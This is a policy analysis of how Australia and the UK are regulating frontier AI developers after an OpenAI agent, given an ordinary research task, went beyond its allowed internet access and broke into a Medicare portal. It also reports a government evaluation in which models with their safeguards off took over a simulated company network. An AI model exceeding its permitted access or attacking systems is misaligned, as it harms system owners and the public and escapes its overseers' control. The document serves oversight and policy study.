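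The reviewers criticised the government too. Its procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The review called for agencies to share information faster and repeated ordinary security advice, such as replacing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet. A better-protected portal might have kept the agent out regardless of what OpenAI did.

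Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute helped conduct the review (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), so it was not an outside inquiry into the government's handling of the incident. On 10 November the government released only the 18 recommendations, and Albanese suggested that it withheld the rest for national security reasons. PM&C has since put the report on its website.

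The government accepted every recommendation, but some commit it to very little. The third recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date. The government made a firmer promise of compulsory reporting in a separate announcement the same day.

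Other recommendations rely on co-operation. One is for closer exchanges with frontier developers, including staff secondments and work with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up in Australia. Another is to keep encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in the country, to give the government more leverage over them. Albanese had made much the same argument about data centres in July. The strategy is reasonable for a country that imports most of its AI, but a government trying to attract these companies may hesitate to fine them.

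### Six duties for frontier developers

The new duties would form part of the AI Standards. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026), Albanese called the standards "world-leading" and said they would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes outside evaluation of models, continuing disclosure of companies' safety frameworks, and security controls for both development and deployment.

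The government has published only brief descriptions of the six duties. The right-hand column below suggests how each might have applied to the June breach.

| Planned duty | Possible effect on the June breach |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls during development and deployment | Limits on the agent's internet access, or an alert when it went beyond them |
| Assess and manage risks | An assessment of the danger before giving an agent without the usual safeguards access to live websites |
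| Allow independent evaluation | A chance to find the behaviour earlier, if evaluators could test internal versions |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | A report in August instead of September |
| Publish a safety and security framework | A public commitment on internal models that others could hold OpenAI to |
| Keep practices up to date | Changes to testing once OpenAI knew about earlier incidents |

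The first two duties matter most for preventing another breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. The planned law could require every frontier developer to have similar monitoring, including those that have not had an incident.

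Applying the duties to companies that operate in Australia, rather than to models on sale there, could also cover unreleased models. OpenAI sells products to Australians, so the law could require it to control such a model even when it tests the model overseas. The government would still have to write this requirement into the bill. The government would also have much less power over a developer that does no business in Australia, although that developer's agent could reach a Medicare website just as easily.

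### The regulator and the AI Safety Institute

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would carry out these checks.

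The institute would no longer have to rely on developers' goodwill for access to their models, because the regulator could penalise a company that refused. It would also have a clear way to act on bad results, by passing them to a body with legal powers.

The government has not said what would happen after a bad result, or whether the regulator could stop a company from releasing a model, order it to correct one, or require an assessment before release. An institute is in a much weaker position if it finds a serious problem after millions of people have started using a model than if it finds the problem during training. The government also has not said whether the institute would do all the evaluations or whether private evaluators could do some.

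The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes *Information Age*, asked who would test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, wanted the government to set clear capability requirements for these people. The society has an interest in professional standards for its members, but the concern is serious because the institute's budget is small and people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce.

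### What the government has not defined

The government describes frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That certainly includes OpenAI, but it is unclear whether it includes a Chinese company whose models are a few months behind the best, or a company that heavily modifies somebody else's model. The government has not announced a compute threshold, a capability test or a list of companies.

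A definition based on companies could avoid some of the EU's difficulties with thresholds. A frontier developer that distils a large model into a small one is still a frontier developer, so the law could cover both models. But this definition could miss a small company that builds one unusually dangerous model.

Reporting rules also need to define "rapidly", which could mean hours or weeks, and what counts as an incident, which could be anything from a successful break-in to a model that misled a tester. The review's phrase, "misaligned behaviour", is especially broad. Developers see a lot of odd behaviour in training, and requiring them to report all of it quickly would overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases, but a duty limited to actual harm would miss warning signs. Such a duty might not cover the Medicare breach, which exposed no personal information and caused little direct damage.

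The government has also not set penalty amounts. In July, Albanese planned to introduce AI Standards legislation early in 2027, but EconoTimes reported in November that the government had set no timetable for the new protections. On 20 November, officials were still planning more consultation before drafting a bill, so companies had no legal text to prepare for.

### The proposed "failure to prevent" offence

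The review also recommended that agencies consider changing the criminal law. Computer-crime offences are aimed at hackers, so prosecutors generally have to prove that a person intended to gain access and knew they had no right to it. In June, an OpenAI employee gave an agent an ordinary research task, and nobody appears to have intended a break-in. A court could not convict the agent, because it is not a person. *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) notes that increasingly autonomous AI raises the question of who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

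Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted anyway. Albanese did not answer directly when asked on 10 November whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The reviewers suggested a standalone offence to deal with this. A company responsible for developing an AI model would commit the offence if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to find an employee who had intended the result. They could focus on what the company did beforehand, such as whether it restricted the agent's internet access and monitored its online activity.

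Australia already has a comparable offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. But bribery usually involves a human wrongdoer, and the law has long defined what a bribe is. An AI offence would have to define what counts as "harmful conduct" by a model, which has no intent in the legal sense. If the test is whether a person would have committed a crime by doing the same thing, prosecutors would still have to ask what the model intended. The law could instead list harmful results, such as unauthorised access to government data, but it would then not cover harms its drafters had not foreseen.

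"Reasonable steps" is also hard to judge when the field changes this quickly. The six duties and the companies' published frameworks would probably help, because a court could compare what a company did with what the regulator required and what the company had promised. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, since prosecutors could use their public commitments against them, so the law may need to require certain commitments in every framework.

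The offence could extend well beyond hacking. Suppose the model in the triage assistant rates women's chest pain as less urgent, and a patient dies waiting. The model's developer might face prosecution if a biased ranking counts as harmful conduct and the developer never tested for it. The software company that sold the assistant might not, because it did not develop the model. This would be odd, because the software company chose to use the model for triage and was better placed to test it for that use. The government could avoid this result by limiting the offence to conduct such as cyberattacks, or by extending it to companies that build systems using the models.

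The reviewers also suggest a simpler option, applying criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance", meaning very serious breaches of the new duties. A prosecutor might then only have to show, for example, that a company had knowingly concealed an incident it was required to report. This would not cover a company that followed every rule and still caused serious harm, so a separate offence might be needed for that case.

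Neither change is in force, and the government has agreed only to consider them. New offences do not normally apply to past conduct, so they would be unlikely to affect OpenAI's position over the June breach.

### The parliamentary committee

Parliament had set up its own inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in August, before the government knew about the breach. Kwon appeared before it in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not appear (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

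Six days later the committee sent Albanese its early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises. The committee proposed placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Companies would have to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The committee also wanted an immediate review of how the government protects its data.

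Resident experts would go further than the independent evaluations in the November plan, because they would work inside the company and could see what goes wrong between tests. They probably would not have noticed the Medicare breach in June, since OpenAI's own staff did not, but they could have reported it in mid-August. It would be hard to get an American company to accept Australian inspectors, or to find inspectors whom several governments trust. Experts who stay a long time may also grow close to the people they are watching.

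The condition on early access would do less, because a company that trained its models in another country could sell them in Australia without meeting it. Applying the condition to sales would cover more companies, but some might delay releasing their models in Australia.

The committee's independence also came into question. One senator was worried about interference after accusations that the government had vetted the October letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The Australia Institute, a think tank, asked in *AI Select Committee*, an opinion piece in The Point, whether the inquiry was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch".

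The committee's final report, in November, made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee backed an AI safety regulator, noting that Albanese had already announced one, and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also recommended a way to make AI companies pay rightsholders for training material, with penalties for companies that did not comply.

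Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia but wanted conditions on the companies that did so. *Pocock* (2026), in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, reported the complaint that the major parties had put AI ahead of the community. The government has not yet acted on the committee's recommendations.

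### How the plan differs from the 2024 guardrails

The 2024 proposal would have put duties on thousands of organisations, from model developers to hospitals. The November plan covers a handful of developers and leaves all other organisations under existing law.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Developers of the most advanced models |
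| General-purpose models | Possibly all of them | Those of frontier developers |
| High-risk uses, such as triage | Covered directly | Left to other laws |
| Incidents | Deployers tell the developer | Developers tell the government |
| Customers' information about a model | Developers must explain its abilities and limits | No such duty announced |
| Enforcement | Three options, none chosen | A dedicated regulator |

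The narrower plan avoids several objections to the guardrails. It could not cover a simple statistical model that classifies flowers, and a small business that uses a chatbot would have no duties under it. Frontier developers already do some of this work for the EU, so their extra cost would depend on how many of the "world-leading" requirements exist nowhere else.

In 2024 the Productivity Commission advised waiting to see what harm general-purpose models caused before writing rules for them. By that test, the Medicare breach strengthens the case for regulating developers. It showed that no existing rule clearly required OpenAI to tell the government quickly, and that computer-crime law was a poor fit for what the agent had done. The incident was too small to show how much harm such gaps could cause, but waiting for a breach that exposed patients' records would have been a poor way to find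 out.

OpenAI's position on the government's plan is unclear. Kwon told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, but he said this a month before the plan was announced, and he did not endorse all six duties or a new criminal offence. Reporting is also among the less demanding requirements for a large company, and it would apply to OpenAI's competitors too.

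The government's own powers also call for caution. Early access to unreleased models would give security agencies tools that are useful for attack as well as defence. A regulator would also hold unusually sensitive information about companies' weaknesses, and the agencies' handling of one email in September gives little reason for confidence. The bill could reduce some of these risks by limiting what agencies may do with a model and requiring strong protection for what companies submit.

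There is still a case for covering high-risk uses. The November plan does not impose duties along the whole supply chain, which CHOICE called for in 2024. A triage assistant built on a small, old model could misjudge patients every day with no frontier developer involved, and those patients would still depend on existing law and perhaps on the undefined digital duty of care.

The new duties might not help much even if the assistant ran on a frontier model. The developer would have to manage risks, but the announcement is mainly about security and serious incidents, and a tendency to underrate women's chest pain might never count as a serious incident. Nothing announced so far would require the developer to tell the software company about the fault.

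## The United Kingdom: a case for binding requirements, and no statute

In February 2024, seven months before Australia proposed its guardrails, the UK government explained why binding duties would probably be necessary for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Labour governments have promised legislation since then, but none has introduced an AI bill. The UK relies on its existing regulators, companies' voluntary commitments, and a government institute that tests models when their developers agree.

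### Five principles for existing regulators

In its March 2023 white paper, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided against a general AI law. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. For example, the medicines regulator would work out what safety meant for diagnostic software, and the financial regulator would work out what fairness meant for credit scoring.

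The government reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on where and how people use it, so regulators who know each field should assess that danger. A central team would look for risks that fell between regulators' remits. The government later provided £10 million to improve regulators' expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. But the principles gave regulators no new powers. A regulator could apply them only to companies within its existing remit, and training a model did not in itself bring a company within any regulator's remit.

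### Why the principles could miss general-purpose models

In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government kept this approach for most AI but identified a weakness in how the approach dealt with general-purpose models. In the government's example, a biased model underlies automated processes in healthcare and recruitment, and people suffer discrimination in both. Each regulator could act in its own field, but the model itself does not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit.

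Many regulators also struggled to enforce existing rules against developers of the most powerful models, because regulators usually apply the law to whoever sells or uses the finished product. These developers therefore had the least clear legal responsibilities, even though their models posed some of the greatest potential risks.

The government illustrated the problem with a fictional case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The model learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. Under equality law, she would normally have to claim against the accountancy firm, which had no part in building the tool. The software company might be liable if it had acted as the firm's agent or had agreed by contract to follow equality law, but the foreign developer would probably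 escape liability.

The government was worried about growth as well as fairness. The company best able to remove bias from a model may have little legal reason to do so, and firms that could be sued over a model they didn't build may decide not to buy AI at all. Duties on developers might therefore increase the use of AI, which gave even a government that called itself "pro-innovation" a reason to impose them.

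### Which developers, and what duties

The new duties would have applied only to the small number of companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. The government treated highly capable but narrow models, such as those built for biology, as a separate group that existing regulators were more likely to cover. It said it might later need to place duties on their developers too, and to consider the role of companies that supply data or computing power.

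The government suggested identifying the models by forecasting their capabilities from two indicators, the compute used in training and results on benchmarks for particular areas of risk. Benchmarks could identify distilled models that a compute threshold misses, but before training a model, a developer would have to extrapolate its results from those of earlier models. The government wanted "dynamic" thresholds that it could change quickly and accepted that it might need a range of them, but it published no figures.

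The possible duties included disclosing information about training data, managing risks, and putting someone at the company in charge of doing so. Developers might also have to address misuse and unfair bias, before or after training. In the triage example, a duty to address unfair bias could have required the developer to deal with a model that rated women's chest pain as less urgent, even though the fault posed no risk of a large-scale disaster.

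The government also saw growing agreement that countries should explore testing the most powerful models before release, including those a developer plans to publish for download. The results could affect how the developer released a model. If tests showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, for instance, the developer might offer it only through an API.

The government was still asking when it might be necessary to pause a model's development, whether some capabilities should trigger controls on open release, and how enforcement should work. It also had to decide whether the law would cover companies abroad, where most of these models come from.

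### The conditions for legislating

The government expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". It would consider binding measures only if existing measures were no longer adequate and it had found targeted ways to reduce the risks. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Finally, it would have to be confident that new duties would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

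Caution was reasonable because early rules could miss the real dangers or quickly become outdated. But the conditions required evidence that a government without legal powers might struggle to get. If companies do not have to report incidents, ministers may not find out that voluntary measures are failing, just as Australia did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI chose to disclose it.

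The government recognised that voluntary measures could weaken. Companies were competing to release more capable models, and their commercial interests might not match the public good. If more companies learned to build such models, it would also become harder to hold them all to their promises.

### From a promised bill to no bill

In *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, the law firm Cooley expected an update on the new duties by the end of 2024. Before then, Labour won the July election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

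The King's Speech sets out the government's plans for legislation at the start of each session of Parliament. In the speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not name a bill. Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, thought Labour's overall approach was still unclear.

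The government promised a consultation in January 2025. *The Guardian* reported that February that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering safety and copyright in the next session.

That session opened on 13 May 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* begins by emphasising energy, defence and economic security. Osborne Clarke counted 37 bills in the programme, but IAPP found none devoted to AI (*King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

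The programme did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, an arrangement regulators call a sandbox. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that industry groups welcomed the idea but warned that businesses still lacked clarity. The think tank Policy Connect called sandboxes useful but no substitute for legislation. A sandbox can help the software company test its triage assistant, but it does not oblige the model's developer to do anything.

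Parliament has also considered a private member's bill, which comes from an individual member instead of the government and rarely becomes law without government support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025. It would have written the five principles into law, created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, and required companies to appoint an AI officer. Anyone training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used. The bill had no special duties for the most capable models.

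### Why the bill has not arrived

In 2024 ministers said they were taking their time to get the law right. They now stress the risk of losing access to models. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because the UK might then lose access to frontier models. He also argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he pointed to how much frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

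Outside explanations for the delay include relations with Washington and copyright. The evidence that the UK delayed the bill to please the Trump administration comes mostly from unnamed sources. But ministers have openly acknowledged that they need American co-operation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister said that the government had been working with the US government and AI companies to keep its early access to models (Narayan, 2026).

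Copyright makes any AI bill harder to pass. When the government took an unrelated data bill through Parliament in 2025, the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add rules requiring AI companies to disclose their training data. A bill about AI would attract the same amendments, and a government that wanted only a few safety duties could face a long copyright dispute involving musicians and newspapers. Ministers were still dealing with the issue in May 2026, when, according to Osborne Clarke, they published a response on AI and copyright.

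A simpler explanation is that ministers disagree. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and his government disbanded the technology department. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, described the pressure on the government to explain its AI strategy. The AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office, and a taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reports on AI directly to the prime minister.

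### Company commitments and the AI Security Institute

Without a statute, the government has relied on companies' promises. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, it asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. It also published a guide to nine good practices, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their parameters from theft. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No UK authority can penalise a company that breaks these promises.

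The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its more than 100 technical specialists test the most advanced models before and after release and research ways to make them safer. If the institute finds a dangerous capability, it discusses safeguards with the developer. The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe, because the government doubted that available tests could show this.

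An evaluation from 1 December 2026 is an example of what the institute gets from voluntary access. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin puts the time at five hours, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

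The test favoured the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that either model could defeat an alert security team. But it supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk, and it gave the government evidence that did not come from the company selling them. Outsiders can rarely run such a test without the developer's help, because customers normally get a model with its safeguards on.

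The institute could not have forced OpenAI to provide the models, delay their release or add safeguards. Both models were already available to the public when the institute published the result. It may have told OpenAI about its findings before then, but no law required OpenAI to act on them.

The institute's access to models is uncertain. Narayan reported in October that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only after weeks of talks to "retain access". In November a cross-party committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but found that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that a company will act if the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

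### The triage assistant under UK law

A hospital in England that uses the triage assistant has to satisfy several regulators, and so does the software company. The model's developer has far fewer regulatory obligations.

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. An assistant that assesses symptoms would probably qualify, so the software company would have to meet safety requirements before selling it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can have an unsafe device removed from the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. As in Australia, these rules do not normally cover the model's developer, though they would if the developer sold a triage tool under its own name.

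NHS clinical safety standards add a second check in England. The software company has to identify how its product could harm patients and record how it has reduced those risks, and the hospital has to do the same for its own use of the product. The company and the hospital could both list "underrates chest pain in women" as a hazard and test for it, but they can't make the model's developer explain why this happens or retrain the model.

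The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects healthcare providers in England, could hold the hospital responsible if its triage became unsafe. The CQC might notice that women with heart attacks were waiting too long, and it could require the hospital to change how it ranked patients. However, it does not regulate the companies whose software the hospital buys.

Data-protection law applies to patients' records. The hospital must have a lawful reason to use them and must assess the risks to patients, and the software company has its own duties if it handles the records. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but kept tighter limits on decisions that rely on health data. Those limits do not apply if a nurse genuinely reviews each ranking. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can also act against the model's developer,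 but only over personal data that the developer handles.

A woman harmed by the delay could bring a discrimination claim against the hospital, as the rejected job applicant could against the accountancy firm. She could also sue the hospital for negligence and, in principle, the software company or the developer, but she would have to show that the company she sued owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm it could have foreseen. As in Australia, the cause of the delay would be hard to prove.

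The Competition and Markets Authority considers that competition and consumer law can apply to developers as well as deployers, so a developer that misled the public about its chatbot could face action. But in the triage example, the developer is selling to another business, so most consumer protection law would not apply.

The software company therefore has to rely on its contract for information about the model's faults. If it also sold the assistant in the EU, it could claim the documentation that EU law requires developers to provide, and use it to improve the British version. A company that sold only in the UK would have no equivalent right, even if the developer had already written the documentation.

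### What other regulators have said

Financial regulators face a similar problem, because banks use models they did not train. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The authorities had argued that existing rules made firms responsible for the technology they used.

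The committee wanted clearer guidance for firms, and tests of how the financial system would cope with a shock involving AI. It also wanted the Treasury to use an existing power to designate important AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties", which would let financial regulators supervise the services they provide to banks. That power could cover a model developer without a new AI law, but because it exists to protect the financial system, it would not help a hospital that used the same model.

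In May 2026, the ICO set out five steps for combating AI-powered cyber threats, according to Osborne Clarke. Better security would help a hospital resist an AI-powered attack, but it would not affect how the AI's developer tested or released it.

### New powers through a cyber security bill

The government has come closest to legislating on frontier models in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about the cyber security of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 4 September 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Days later, a government spokesperson said the government should not assume that existing rules would always be enough, according to *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business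 Quarter, 2026).

Some members of Parliament wanted an emergency "kill switch". *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported a similar call from peers. Such a power might stop an attack running on computers in Britain, but it could not stop a model running in another country. Shutting down a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals that depended on it.

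On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the UK could not "rely solely" on AI companies to assess their own risks. He announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government was considering how the cyber bill could cover near misses and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes his promise to "legislate wherever necessary" and his advice, which had no legal force, that companies should not release systems they cannot adequately control.

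A week later the government proposed a change to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the change is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. But Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier.

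Smith opposes the clause, so her reading may be the broadest one, but it fits the government's description. Finding out why an AI agent broke into a power company might well require information and tests from the developer. How far the powers extend will depend on further regulations, which the government plans to write after consulting industry. Smith's objection that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause is serious because much of the detail would come later.

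If Smith is right, the clause could also apply to the developer of the model in the triage assistant, since hospitals provide an essential service. But the bill is about security and keeping services running, so a model that ranked women too low would not count as a cyber incident, though an agent that shut down the hospital's computers would.

### A narrow law, a broad law or no law yet

A narrow law would give legal force to what the AI Security Institute already does by agreement. It could require frontier developers to provide models for testing before release and to report serious incidents, and it could let a public authority stop a release that was too dangerous. These powers correspond to three of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified. The law would affect few companies, most of which already do some of this work voluntarily or for the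 EU. Narayan's statements support the case for it, because a government that cannot rely solely on companies needs a way to act when they refuse.

A narrow law would give the hospital's patients no new protection. The committee wants a broader approach that combines targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for breaches, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm could cover the fault in the triage assistant, and a right to a remedy could help the patient. But Parliament would have to specify how much developers must do to prevent harm from products they have never seen.

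A broad law would also take longer to agree. Adding copyright to the bill in 2025 was meant to make the law more complete, but no law resulted. Parliament could pass a narrow law first and add a simple duty for developers to tell business customers about a model's known limitations. That would not settle who pays when a patient is harmed, but the software company could at least test for faults the developer had already found.

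The case for waiting has become stronger in one respect since 2024, because losing access to frontier models would now do more damage. Government teams have used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 participating departments, according to Narayan. Attackers can use such models too, so even a few months' delay in access could leave the UK less well defended. The *Guardian* report that Constantin cites also describes officials' fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

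The available figures suggest that the risk to ordinary access is real but limited. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, although the UK has no AI statute. The comparison is rough, because the EU also has other strict digital laws and a bigger market that companies are reluctant to leave. The figures also count all releases equally, though delaying one leading model could matter more than delaying several minor ones.

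A company loses no sales, however, by refusing government testers early access to its models. Even so, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine their developers. Binding rules evidently do not end this co-operation. A badly designed British law might still end it, for example by requiring the institute to pass everything it learned to a regulator that could use the information to impose fines.

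Reynolds is right that the UK cannot control what developers do in California or China. But it can make rules for products sold in Britain, as the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, has pointed out, and it already does this for foreign medical devices. Byrne's argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because a sales ban would not remove copies already in use. The committee says Chinese companies are increasingly releasing such models.

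The committee and Reynolds also disagree about what is good for growth. The committee cites estimates that AI could raise UK labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, worth up to £38 billion in extra annual output. It argues that businesses and the public will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that the year's incidents have damaged that trust. Reynolds worries that businesses and the public will not have the best models to adopt. The estimates do not show whether a law would increase or reduce the benefit.

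Both sides want international rules. The committee is collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK can secure during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for testing before release to become the norm. A convention would answer Reynolds's objection to acting alone, but countries could take years to agree on one. Parliament would probably still have to pass a law before the convention bound any developer in the UK.
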